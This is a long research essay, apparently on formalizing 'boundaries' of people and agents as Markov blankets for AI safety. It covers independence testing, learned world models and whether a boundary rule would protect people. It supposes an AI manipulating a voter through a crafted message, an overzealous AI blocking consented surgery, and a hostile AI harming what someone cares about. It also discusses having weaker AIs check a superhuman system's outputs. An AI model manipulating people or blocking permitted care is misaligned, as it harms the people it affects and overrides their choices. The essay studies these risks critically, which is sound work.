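Kennaway describes another difficulty with experiments that try to set the controlled variable itself. Either the intervention overpowers the controller, leaving the system in a state from which little can be learned about its normal operation, or the controller counteracts the intervention and the variable never takes the intended value. A candle placed beside a thermostat seems to cool the rest of the room, and someone who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a sensor in the furnace that detects candles.

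This could help with agent detection. Kennaway points out that if an observer disturbs a variable in a way that ought to change it and it hardly moves, this suggests a control system is at work, and the observer can then look for whatever is counteracting the disturbance. A disturbance small enough for the system to counteract might therefore reveal that something is keeping its interior stable. The thermostat would pass this test too, so the test detects regulators in general, and agents are only one kind of regulator.

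### Two systems that look like one

Hidden common causes produce the opposite error, a connection where there is none. Two strangers who put up their umbrellas at the same moment seem to influence each other if the AI has no variable for rain.

If two of the toy bacteria are in the same drop of water, their receptors usually match because both copy the nutrient. An AI that records the nutrient finds that the receptors are independent given the nutrient, and leaves the cells unconnected. If it records only the receptors and signals, the receptors stay dependent whatever other recorded variables it conditions on. If it also assumes there are no hidden common causes, it must connect the two receptors, which makes the second cell's receptor part of the first cell's blanket.

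An AI that cannot record everything can use a method that allows for hidden causes. The best known is fast causal inference (FCI), which puts a circle at the end of a connection when the data don't determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. For the two cells, every end would get a circle, because either receptor might influence the other, or something unrecorded might influence both. The output correctly leaves these possibilities open, but the AI can't tell from it that there are two separate cells.

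FCI is also slow when there are many variables. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (Li, Xie et al., 2026) speeds it up by finding a group of variables that separates two others, solving the two sides independently, and merging the results. The method provably recovers everything that observation can determine, even with hidden causes, but it doesn't remove any of the circles. To distinguish the two cells, the AI would have to record the nutrient or intervene. Forcing one receptor on would leave the other at 50%.

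### Why a blanket is hard to test for

All of these methods rely on deciding from a finite sample whether two things are independent given a third. This is straightforward if the boundary has only a few possible states. The AI groups its observations by the boundary's state and checks whether the interior and environment vary independently within each group.

A boundary with continuous variables, such as temperatures, never takes exactly the same value twice, so each group contains only one observation. One observation is not enough to tell whether anything varies together. The AI has to combine observations in which the boundary was nearly the same, and assume that small differences in the boundary make only small differences to everything else.

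*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives an example where recovering causal structure from observations fails. Let C be a continuous variable, and let A and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of C plus some independent noise. A and B are independent given C. But nobody measures C to thirty decimal places, so C looks irrelevant, and A and B have a correlation of about 0.89 with the paper's choice of noise. C is a perfect Markov blanket between A and B, but it would appear to leave them strongly dependent.

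*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can avoid this problem in general. Suppose that, for every possible continuous distribution, a test wrongly reports a leak in a perfect blanket at most 5% of the time. It will then detect any real leak at most 5% of the time, however many observations it has. Ignoring the data and reporting a leak at random one time in twenty would work as well. This is because every leaking system has a perfectly separated counterpart in which the relevant detail is too fine for that test to detect.

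Many practical tests have a weaker guarantee. They limit false alarms only after enough observations, and the number needed may depend on the distribution. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that even a test with this weaker guarantee cannot eventually detect every leak. Any such test will report some leaks barely more often than it raises false alarms, even with unlimited data.

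These theorems cover all continuous distributions, including implausible ones. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists assumptions that make testing possible again, such as smoothness, which rules out sudden changes in behaviour when the boundary changes slightly. Smoothness is reasonable for a cell membrane, which cannot respond to extremely small differences. He and colleagues also doubt that the impossibility result explains why popular tests so often fail in practice. They attribute the false alarms to ordinary errors in estimating how each side depends on the boundary, and find that settings that make a test more sensitive also tend to produce more false alarms.

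The number of variables is a more serious obstacle for an AI than hidden decimals. A boundary of 20 yes-or-no variables has about a million possible states, most of which would never appear in a thousand observations. Averin and colleagues report that tests become more likely to miss a real dependence as they condition on more variables. When a test misses one, the algorithm deletes a true connection and can get the direction of others wrong.

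### Somebody has to choose the threshold

Since real boundaries leak a little, an AI doesn't need to know whether the conditional mutual information is exactly zero. It could ask whether it is zero or at least some amount ε. Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025), in *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, work out how many observations are enough to tell these apart when every variable has a limited number of values. If the interior and environment have one yes-or-no variable each and the boundary has K possible states, their bound for small ε grows roughly as

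K^(7/8) / ε

Halving the threshold doubles the number of observations needed. Adding one yes-or-no variable to the boundary multiplies that number by about 1.8, and adding ten multiplies it by about 430. This is better than learning the whole distribution, but the number of observations needed still grows exponentially with the number of boundary variables.

Sutherland has a similar positive result for continuous variables. For any fixed threshold, there is a test that eventually detects every dependence above it while controlling false alarms. Sutherland also shows that this control is lost if the threshold is gradually lowered as data accumulate so that no leak goes undetected forever. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) likewise recommends measuring effect sizes instead of relying on exact independence tests.

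The choice of threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so statistics alone can't determine it. When the water around the leaking bacterium contained poison one time in a hundred, its infiltration was about 0.04 bits per step. A threshold of 0.05 bits would classify that cell as sealed, although its membrane stops none of the poison. A threshold of 0.01 bits would detect the leak, but it might also count every draught and background noise as a violation.

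### What the learning methods achieve

Grow-Shrink, one of the oldest ways to learn a Markov boundary, starts with an empty set. It adds any variable that is informative about the target given those already in the set, then removes any that have become redundant. Later methods mostly refine this idea. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compared four standard algorithms on graphs with and without causal loops, and in each setting the four performed about as well as one another.

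Adding variables one at a time fails when they are informative only in combination. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) gives the example of three coins and a light that usually comes on when the number of heads is odd. No single coin or pair of coins is informative about the light, so Grow-Shrink adds none of them. In a second example, the light usually comes on when exactly one coin shows heads, which makes each coin slightly informative on its own. Grow-Shrink found all of the true boundary from 1,000 observations, but only 28% of it from 100. The paper's method, which considers each variable together with up to two others, found all of it from 100.

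Nguyen, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning*, work on much larger problems. They train one neural network to estimate how uncertain any variable remains once any chosen set of others is known. For each target, they keep adding whichever variable reduces the uncertainty most, then remove those that make almost no difference. On linear data an exact formula replaces the network. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported variables that belong to the boundary with the share of the boundary that the method finds:

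| Data | Variables | Observations | New method | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear | 5,000 | 5,000 | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Simulated, nonlinear | 100 | 5,000 | 87.5% | 68.0% |
| Proteins in human cells | 11 | 853 | 84.5% | 64.7% |
| Simulated gene network (SynTReN) | 20 | 500 | 68.2% | 33.0% |
| Simulated gene network (SERGIO) | 100 | 9,000 | 84.2% | 33.8% |

The impressive result in the first row came from a test where variables had only 1.5 connections on average and every influence was linear. The drop to 68% on a network of 20 genes is more relevant to living things. The method's guarantee also assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and the user chooses the thresholds at which the method stops adding and removing variables.

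Nguyen and colleagues then used the learned boundaries as a starting point for finding the arrows, which was harder. The true graph for the 11 proteins has 17 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would need 17 corrections, each adding, removing or reversing one arrow. The best graph needed 10. For the 20 genes, the best graph needed 19 corrections, against 24 for an empty one. Both results were better than those of the five rival methods on the same data.

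Each of these boundaries surrounds a single variable. An AI could get a blanket for a whole cell or person by pooling the blankets of all the variables inside it, then removing any variables that are themselves inside. Any mistake about one variable would then carry over to the combined blanket, and the AI would still need to know which variables to pool. The experimenters also supplied the variables, one column of data per protein or gene, whereas an AI that learns from video or text has to form its own.

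## What does a learned world model represent?

A network trained on video converts each frame into a long list of numbers, and training adjusts the conversion until the network predicts well. An AI using such a network to measure infiltration would have to know which numbers describe a person. It would also need accurate predictions for situations in which something might cross that person's boundary.

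Calling a network a "world model" doesn't guarantee either of these. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what such a model should predict. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that one can view even a policy, which only chooses actions, as containing a model of the world.

### The environment, the agent and the two together

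Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish three things that a model can describe:

- An environment model predicts what an agent will observe, for any actions it might take.
- An agent model predicts what the agent will do, for any observations it might receive.
- A joint model predicts the actions and observations that actually occur when the two interact.

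Critch's decision rule for a person is close to an agent model, because it predicts what she will do from what has reached her.

Each model has the fewest states that allow accurate prediction, so two histories share a state whenever they lead to the same predictions. The three models can have very different numbers of states. In the paper's main example, the environment has a hidden state that is 0 or 1. An agent can reset it, which replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss, or hold it, which leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a reading of the hidden state that is correct, say, nine times in ten.

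To predict readings for any sequence of actions, a model has to track the probability that the hidden state is 1. After a reset and a reading of 1, this probability is 90%. Each time the agent holds and reads 1 again, it rises, first to 98.8%, then to 99.9%, without ever reaching 100%. Each value implies a slightly different chance that the next reading will be 1, so the environment model needs infinitely many states.

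Now add a simple controller. It resets, then holds. If the reading after the hold is 1, it holds once more before resetting, and if the reading is 0 it resets at once. The agent model needs only three states, one for each point in this routine. The joint model needs five:

| Readings since the last reset | Next action | Chance that the hidden state is 1 | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
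| Routine finished | Reset | Anywhere from 1.2% to 99.9% | 50% |
| 1 | Hold | 90% | 82% |
| 0 | Hold | 10% | 18% |
| 1, then 1 | Hold | 98.8% | 89% |
| 0, then 1 | Hold | 50% | 50% |

The first row combines histories in which the hidden state is almost certainly 1 with others in which it is almost certainly 0. The joint model predicts the actual behaviour perfectly without distinguishing them, because the controller is about to toss the coin again. If the controller held instead, the chance of reading 1 would be about 90% after some of these histories and 11% after others. The joint model can't be used to compute these probabilities.

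An AI trained on recordings could have the same gap in its model of a person. Suppose a hospital robot has always left when a patient drew her curtain. A model that fits the robot's records perfectly can use the same state for a patient sleeping behind the curtain and a patient undressing there, if the robot leaves either way and later records don't reveal the difference. A boundary test depends on what would happen if the robot opened the curtain. But histories in which it does so have probability zero in the records, so they contribute nothing to infiltration, whether one takes the average or the maximum.

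Baltieri and colleagues also define an environment model restricted to actions the agent might take. For any other action, this model returns a failure symbol and stays in a failure state from then on. In the example, it has six states: the five above and the failure state. They prove that the joint model completely determines this restricted model. Recordings of the interaction can therefore support the restricted model, but going beyond it requires extra assumptions about untried actions.

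The failure symbol is useful because it distinguishes an action that has no effect from an action for which there are no data. An ordinary neural network has no such symbol, so its prediction for an untried action has the same format as all its others.

### Which histories count?

A commenter on Critch's definition raised a related problem using Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which blob-like patterns glide across the screen. A glider that keeps its shape when disturbed seems to have a boundary. But infiltration, as Critch defines it, is calculated from a probability distribution over histories, so someone has to choose which histories of Lenia to include.

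The simplest choice is an empty world in which a single glider drifts in a random direction. There, many arbitrary regions have very low infiltration. For example, the front half of the glider shows which way the glider is heading, so knowing the rest of the world doesn't improve predictions of what that half will do next. Its infiltration is zero, like the whole glider's.

Suppose that a bullet hits the glider's back edge at random in half of all time steps, and that each hit makes the whole glider swerve one step later. If the interior is everything inside the glider's edge, the passive boundary has already registered the hit, so infiltration is still zero. If the interior lies within the front half, the hit is in the environment and provides one bit per step about what the front half will do. Infiltration therefore distinguishes the whole glider from its front half only if the histories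 include threats, and the difference is smaller when threats are rare, just as rarer poison lowered the bacterium's infiltration.

Including every imaginable threat wouldn't work either, because some starting conditions make everything in Lenia decay into noise, and no boundary survives in those histories. The commenter proposed weighting histories by what can result from the world's stable mechanisms, such as a gun that fires in random directions or a scarce supply of food. That would mean starting with a causal model of those mechanisms and using interventions to test for boundaries, much as Kenton and colleagues do for agents.

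This seems right for Lenia, where the programmer can list the mechanisms. It is harder to apply to people, because some of the most important threats to them may come from mechanisms that do not exist yet. A powerful AI would be one, and no record of people's lives so far shows what it could do to them.

Making agents act unpredictably while data is being recorded can widen the range of histories. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell (2026), in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, describe a car's model that learns to accelerate when the car beside it moves, because both cars usually move when the light turns green. The researchers replaced some of the experts' actions with random ones in simulations where agents had to open doors in a particular order, steer around one another, or pass in a narrow corridor.

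Ghosh and colleagues then tested the learned models on agents that behaved adversarially. Increasing the share of random actions cut prediction error by up to a factor of 100. Giving the models a causal graph mattered much less. Across 1,240 trained models, those with more accurate graphs also predicted better, but this was because random actions improved both. The connection disappeared at a fixed share of random actions. A model with no graph did just as well if it could observe the full state. The graph helped when agents saw only part of their surroundings, though a corrupted graph was worse than none.

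This is fairly good news for measuring infiltration, which depends on accurate conditional probabilities and doesn't strictly require an explicit graph. The cost of the data is a bigger worry. According to the error bound in the paper, the number of recordings needed grows as

1 / σⁿ

where σ is the share of random actions and n is the number of agents. If each agent acts at random 10% of the time, every additional agent multiplies the requirement by ten. Ghosh and colleagues also advise against randomising actions uniformly outside a simulation unless there is a separate safety layer.

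### When do a network's numbers match separate things?

Even with the right histories, an AI still has to find variables in the network. Causal representation learning tries to recover the hidden causes of raw data, such as the positions of objects in a video, and the causal graph that connects them. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) describes two levels of success. In the better case, each number in the network corresponds to one true variable, though its name and scale may differ. In the weaker case, groups of numbers correspond to groups of variables, and the variables within each group may be mixed.

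Recovery in groups would be enough for a boundary test, provided that no group mixes variables from both sides of the boundary. The symmetric cell from the section on physical boundaries shows how such mixing can go unnoticed. Its nutrient level x and internal signal y each exchange influence with the receptor b but not with each other. Suppose a network represents the cell with b and two mixtures:

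u = (x + y) / √2

v = (x − y) / √2

Nothing is lost, since x and y can be calculated from u and v. Substituting the mixtures into the cell's equations gives

du = (√2 cb − u) dt + noise

db = (√2 cu − b) dt + noise

dv = −v dt + noise

The noises are still independent. In these variables, u interacts with the receptor, and v drifts on its own without affecting anything. The three variables satisfy every test for a blanket, with b separating u from v. But u and v are each half nutrient and half signal, so neither is inside or outside the cell. More observations of the undisturbed cell would not reveal the mistake, because the mixed description predicts them exactly as well as the true one.

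If conditions change so that the nutrient fluctuates more while the noise inside the cell stays the same, u and v become correlated, which suggests that they share an ingredient. Many methods therefore use data from several environments. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) proves that in the linear case, under certain assumptions, unlimited data from at least as many environments as there are hidden variables determine those variables and their causal graph, apart from a limited ambiguity.

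In practice, these methods can fail even on simple systems. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three of them on a light tunnel, in which a lamp shines through two polarising filters onto a camera. The five hidden causes were the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew the true values.

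The first method received 60,000 images from six environments. The mean correlation between its variables and the true ones was 0.285, where 1 would be perfect. On images from a noise-free simulator of the same tunnel, the correlation was 0.891. Its causal graphs for the real images differed greatly across five runs and needed 7.6 corrections on average, compared with 2 for the simulated images. The real images did contain the necessary information, since an ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five causes from them. Gamella and colleagues think the method failed because it assumes that images depend on their causes without noise, which isn't true of any real camera.

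Another method, which compares camera images with sensor readings, recovered the colours but not the filter angles. The third method uses sequences labelled with what the experimenter changed at each step, and it failed on both real and simulated images. Gamella and colleagues cannot rule out that these two methods would have succeeded with other settings. Still, a tunnel with five causes is far simpler than a hospital ward, and the researchers chose every intervention in the tunnel.

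Published scores are often much better on synthetic data. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 on a standard benchmark of computer-generated images. Its test measures how well a flexible formula can reconstruct the true variables from the learned ones. The mixtures u and v would get a perfect score on such a test, since a formula can reconstruct x and y from them. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) finds that every metric it examines for this purpose fails in at least one common situation. One metric gives a perfect score for separating the variables even when the network has lost nine in ten of them.

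More encouraging evidence comes from networks that learned to separate hidden processes without being designed to find causes. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict sequences generated by five hidden processes. At each step the five outputs were combined into one of 432 symbols, and nothing in the data showed that the symbols had parts. A network would need 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only ten in total to track the five processes separately.

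After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the network represented the processes in nearly perpendicular directions. Networks with far more capacity than they needed gave similar results. Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are conditionally independent given the observed symbols. The processes can influence one another, as long as the symbols account for all the dependence between them. The symbols then act as a blanket between the processes, and the geometry of the network's activations reflects that separation.

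The geometry can also show a separation that doesn't exist. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some symbols with random ones. An observer can't tell which symbols are genuine, so beliefs about the five processes become correlated, and tracking them separately makes predictions worse. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later added dimensions to capture the correlations, but with a little noise they stayed at about ten throughout training. An AI that read boundaries off these directions would be most likely to miss weak leaks across them.

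The researchers also knew about the five processes beforehand. They found each process's directions by varying that process while holding the other four fixed, and they say finding such directions without this help will require new tools.

### Good predictions from the wrong structure

Astronomers could predict the planets' positions before Newton explained their orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in systems outside its training data.

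Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one formula, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, velocities and positions, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

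They found a similar pattern with the board game Othello. Networks trained on 20 million games usually predicted legal moves. To test whether a network organised games by board position, the team trained it briefly on small datasets with made-up labels that depended only on the position. A network that organised games this way should then treat games that reach the same position alike, and usually treat games that reach different positions differently. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for the first and 0.62 for the second. A transformer that had seen no games before this test scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had made the transformer worse at telling different positions apart.

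The trained networks tended to merge positions that allow the same legal moves. When the team had a network reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the legal moves exactly right. A network that modeled people similarly might represent the internal states that affect what they do next and represent the rest less precisely. A patient with a slow internal bleed may behave just like a healthy one for an hour, so the network might not distinguish them during that hour, even though the difference matters a great deal.

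These results show that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee the right structure, but they don't show that the structure is missing from the networks. The test measures how a network generalises from a few examples. Other researchers have recovered Othello boards from the activations of similar networks, and Vafa and colleagues mention that another team recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data after modifying the network's architecture for that purpose.

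Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) had a clearer success in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*. They trained transformers on sequences of actions, with no descriptions of the states in between. Standard planning programs could use some of the resulting models to solve problems with new starting points and goals. One design had the built-in structure of STRIPS, a planning language that describes each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it changes. A standard transformer also worked well with a particular attention mechanism. With other mechanisms it failed on long sequences, but a symbolic model extracted from a transformer trained on short sequences worked on long ones too.

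In these domains every fact is either true or false and every action has definite effects, so the researchers could check the learned models exactly. Nobody can check a model learned from street video this way. The Shanghai team warns that a video generator can produce realistic scenes without preserving hidden state or the effects of interventions, though they report no experiment on this. For example, a generator might draw a child convincingly but stop representing her when she walks behind a parked van.

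### What a capable agent must have learned

An AI that can achieve many goals may need an accurate world model, whatever its designers intended. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for agents that accept goals made up of a series of steps. If such an agent is nearly as likely to achieve long enough goals as the best possible agent, an observer can work out the probabilities that govern its environment just from the actions it chooses.

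Their method asks the agent to choose between two bets. The mouse on ice, for example, reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time. An agent in its place presses one of two buttons, then tries the same move 100 times. Button A wins if the move succeeds at most k times, and button B wins if it succeeds more than k times. A perfect agent presses whichever button is more likely to win, so it presses B when k = 60 and A when k = 90. As k increases, the agent switches from B to A at about 75, which reveals the 75% probability without anyone looking inside the agent.

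For an imperfect agent, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals and δ is the agent's shortfall compared with the best possible agent. If n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error for the mouse's 75% is at most 0.065. With goals a hundred times as long, it is at most about 0.0065. The team also tested a simplified method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless. The average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

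Agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an action has one chance in a thousand of seriously injuring someone, the error bound for n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent could treat the injury as impossible and stay within that bound.

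Irreversible events are a deeper problem, because the theorem assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. The method relies on the agent being able to return to the same situation repeatedly. The assumption fails in a world where people can die, because no sequence of actions brings a dead person back to life. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover the events that a boundary is most needed to prevent.

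The original theorem applies only to agents that observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and sometimes choose at random, provided that δ is less than one half. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is less surprising than it sounds because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. The agent needs to know the probabilities only to decide which bet to take at the start, and can then succeed by moving at random.

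If the goals refer to what the agent can observe, the conclusion no longer follows. An agent that can observe nothing useful may do as well as possible without knowing anything about the hidden states. This matters because what happens inside people is mostly hidden. Developers tend to train an AI on goals whose success they can check, and it could do well on all of these without modelling anyone's interior. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

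These methods recover a table that gives, for each state of the whole environment and each action, the probability of every possible next state. The table doesn't divide the states into variables, so it contains no interior, boundary or environment. Even four states can be described by two yes-or-no variables in three different ways. For example, if the variables are whether a receptor is on and whether a signal is on, either can be replaced with whether the two match. All three descriptions fit the same table, but they can differ on which variables influence which.

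The table doesn't mark any changes as decisions either. If a woman steps aside when a robot approaches, the table gives a high probability that she will be somewhere else at the next time step, just as it gives a high probability that a dropped cup will fall. The theorem also assumes that these probabilities stay the same over time. If she learns to trust the robot and stops stepping aside, the assumption fails unless the states include what she has learned.

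Richens and colleagues also point out that if two variables change within the same time step, the table is usually compatible with either one causing the other, and an agent can achieve all its goals without knowing which is right. Richens and Everitt had proved earlier that an agent needs a causal model if it can adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment. A causal model is closer to what a boundary test requires, because it describes what would happen under interventions. But their theorem starts from a given list of variables, so it doesn't explain how the agent would come to have a variable for a person.

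## Would guarding the boundary protect the person inside it?

Suppose an AI has variables for a person, finds her boundary correctly, and its only rule is never to cross that boundary. The AI could still take control of her mind without breaking the rule, and the rule would forbid surgery that could save her life.

### A beam and a message

Let one bit in a woman's interior represent whether she intends to vote yes or no in a referendum. A bit in the environment represents how someone else wants her to vote, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In the first case, that person aims a beam of radiation at her brain. The beam bypasses her senses and makes the interior bit match the environmental one with probability 0.9. Nothing in her present interior or boundary reveals the environmental bit, so the infiltration at that step is

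1 − H(0.9) ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits

where H(0.9) is the uncertainty about her intention that remains for someone who knows the environmental bit.

In the second case, the same person sends her a message so well crafted that she always intends to vote as he wants after reading it. At the first step, the message reaches her eyes, which changes her passive boundary but not her interior. At the second step, her interior changes, but what her eyes registered already predicts that change exactly, so the environment adds no further information. Infiltration is therefore zero at both steps, even though the sender's wish and her final intention share one bit of information, almost twice as much as with the beam.

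An AI that watched only for infiltration would block the beam and let the message through. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* similarly objected that it is little comfort to know an attacker can hijack you only through the proper channel. Critch's decision rule doesn't detect the problem either. The rule "intend whatever the message says" predicts the woman perfectly, so its description error is zero. An error would appear only if the message led her to do something that ended her ability to make decisions.

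The beam's measured infiltration, like the poisoned bacterium's, depends on how much the environment varies. If the beam set the bit to 1 every time, the measured infiltration would be zero. An AI could correct this by working out what would happen if someone switched the beam off. The same correction doesn't help with the message, because removing the message changes her interior only by changing what she sees.

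### What counts as piercing?

Davidad's own definition relies on such a comparison. In a comment on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, he imagined a simplified model of a person in which all influence passes through her boundary. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model's predictions worse, relative to the best model that uses the same variables but lets influence cross. He then applied the definition to seven cases from another reader:

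| Action | Does it pierce her boundary? | Davidad's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting her by speaking | Probably not | Speech reaches her through the senses in the usual way, unless the sound causes damage |
| Destroying all her sources of food | Almost surely not | A separate requirement has to cover food and water |
| Withholding a cure while she dies | Definitely not | Failing to help is not an impact |
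| Encasing her house in concrete while she is inside | Probably | People can normally walk to nearby streets |
| Giving her food she would have bought anyway | Probably not | She can still refuse it |
| Offering a bad trade that she will accept because of an ad | Definitely not | It exploits a tendency that the trader did not corrupt |
| Showing her the ad | Maybe | It depends on whether the ad works like ordinary human influence |

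He called the last case a weak point of the whole idea and wanted further protection against psychological harm, including persuasion by a superhuman AI. One option was to ban all communication between autonomous superhuman systems and people. Less capable AIs would check the systems' proposed actions and reject any that a person could read as a message. Another option was to adopt a criterion for deception, which would require modelling what people believe. A commenter thought the ban was probably out of the question, since governments already use such systems as weapons in economic conflict.

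In the concrete example, Davidad noted that more concrete would cause no additional prediction error if the person was already effectively imprisoned. His test therefore offers less protection to people whose lives are already restricted, because it detects departures from what is normal for them. It also misses any manipulation common enough for the model to expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of good reasons, so he might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, or make her feel guilty. All three tactics are familiar enough that a good model of human conversation would predict their effects.

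A simpler version of the problem occurs in biology. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that many viruses enter a cell without breaking through its membrane, because the cell lets them in. Cells also let in nutrients, and the commenter could not distinguish the two cases without referring to the cell's preferences. An observer who measures only the route of an influence cannot tell whether it helps or harms the bacterium or the voter.

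An AI can also hurt someone without influencing them. *a necessary membrane formalism feature* gives the example of an AI that creates minds Steve cares about and makes them suffer without letting him find out. Nothing that happens to Steve depends on this, so his infiltration is zero. Adding a rule against this attack would not be enough, because a cleverer AI would find others that no human designer had thought of. Steve's boundary also cannot include everything he cares about, since other people may care about the same things and want the opposite. The post therefore argues that his boundary must include the AI's choice of which preferences about Steve to adopt.

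This argument is strong for a hostile, autonomous AI, the case the post sets out to discuss. But a say in what the AI wants is more like a political right than a boundary, and no one could find it by analysing the causal structure of Steve's body.

### The surgeon and the tumour

The rule also fails in the other direction. A tumour grows out of the patient's own cells, so its growth depends on her interior and adds no infiltration. Suppose she needs an operation to remove it and is equally likely to have it today or tomorrow, depending on when a theatre becomes free. If we treat the operation as a single time step and the incision as a direct route to her interior, the hospital's schedule gives one bit of information about whether she will still have the tumour tonight, and the rule counts that bit as infiltration.

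Critch would classify the operation as a crossing but not a violation if it follows from the patient's own decision rule, as with the two paramecia that open their membranes to each other. Her interior contains what she knows and wants, her passive boundary receives the surgeon's explanation, and her decision rule produces a signature, after which the surgeon does what she agreed to.

But the manipulated voter's decision rule also ran without interruption. If a surgeon falsely told the patient that she had a tumour, her decision rule would process the lie and produce the same signature. To rule this out, the test needs to consider how she reached her decision as well as whether she made it. The Belmont Report, which Critch cites as a precedent, requires that people receive adequate information, understand it, and agree voluntarily, and none of these conditions is an amount of information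 crossing a boundary.

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Davidad used surgery to explain why he wanted "boundary protocols", his and Lakin's term for rules about when one party may cross another's boundary. Without them, he said, an overzealous AI could keep the scalpel out, and neither the patient nor the surgeon could stop it. He thought Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly better than his own plan if it worked, but he didn't see how to fill in the mathematics.

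A protocol would have to track more than a present decision. The patient is unconscious during the operation, so her decision rule then neither permits nor refuses anything. The surgeon relies on consent she gave earlier, which covered the tumour but not a healthy kidney, and which she could have withdrawn that morning. Someone who arrives unconscious after a car crash has given no consent. In *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, an exchange about davidad's plan, one participant answered the surgery objection by saying that consent removes the conflict, then added that consent does not always cancel a violation.

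Mathematicians who met in April 2024 to work on these ideas had trouble agreeing on terms. According to the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), they made different assumptions about the underlying objects, and each had to translate what the others said. The writer wanted to debate what "boundary" and "boundary violation" should mean, but the group first had to work out more basic vocabulary.

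### Whose boundary?

Lakin asked davidad whether he meant the boundaries around moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and davidad agreed. They mainly had humans in mind, but also plants and animals to some degree, and perhaps nations and institutions. That list doesn't come from a test for agency. A company adapts to changed consequences far more readily than a newborn baby does, but few people would protect the company before the baby. A vet can wrong an animal by causing it needless pain, even though the animal may not be much of an agent or able to consent to treatment.

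Boundaries also contain one another, so protecting one can mean exposing another. If a father beats his daughter, an AI guarding the family's boundary would keep a social worker out, while an AI guarding the daughter's might let the social worker in. The same conflict arises when a company wants to keep its records private and those records show that it has poisoned its workers. Even if the AI locates both boundaries correctly, it still has to know which has priority.

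In pregnancy, the two boundaries are even harder to separate. Everything that reaches a foetus passes through the woman's body, and an operation on the foetus has to cross her boundary first. A causal graph could represent every exchange of oxygen, nutrients and drugs between them without showing whether the foetus has a claim of its own or how strong that claim is. A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked how boundaries come into existence, suggesting that a child has none before conception and full ones at perhaps 10, 15 or 20. The commenter also asked how a person's boundaries should fade as she gradually loses agency before death. If protection faded with agency, it would be weakest for the people least able to protect themselves.

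Another reader, responding to davidad's dialogue, proposed that law and custom should set some boundaries. Property lines and a town's powers vary from place to place, and there may be several workable ways to draw them. Designers could build an AI to respect boundaries the law already protects. The reader thought subjective choices might also be needed to decide when a foetus or baby gets its own boundary, whether euthanasia always violates one, and how much alcohol someone may serve a guest. The Foresight Institute's *Working Group 3* likewise discussed societal and cultural boundaries alongside physical and psychological ones.

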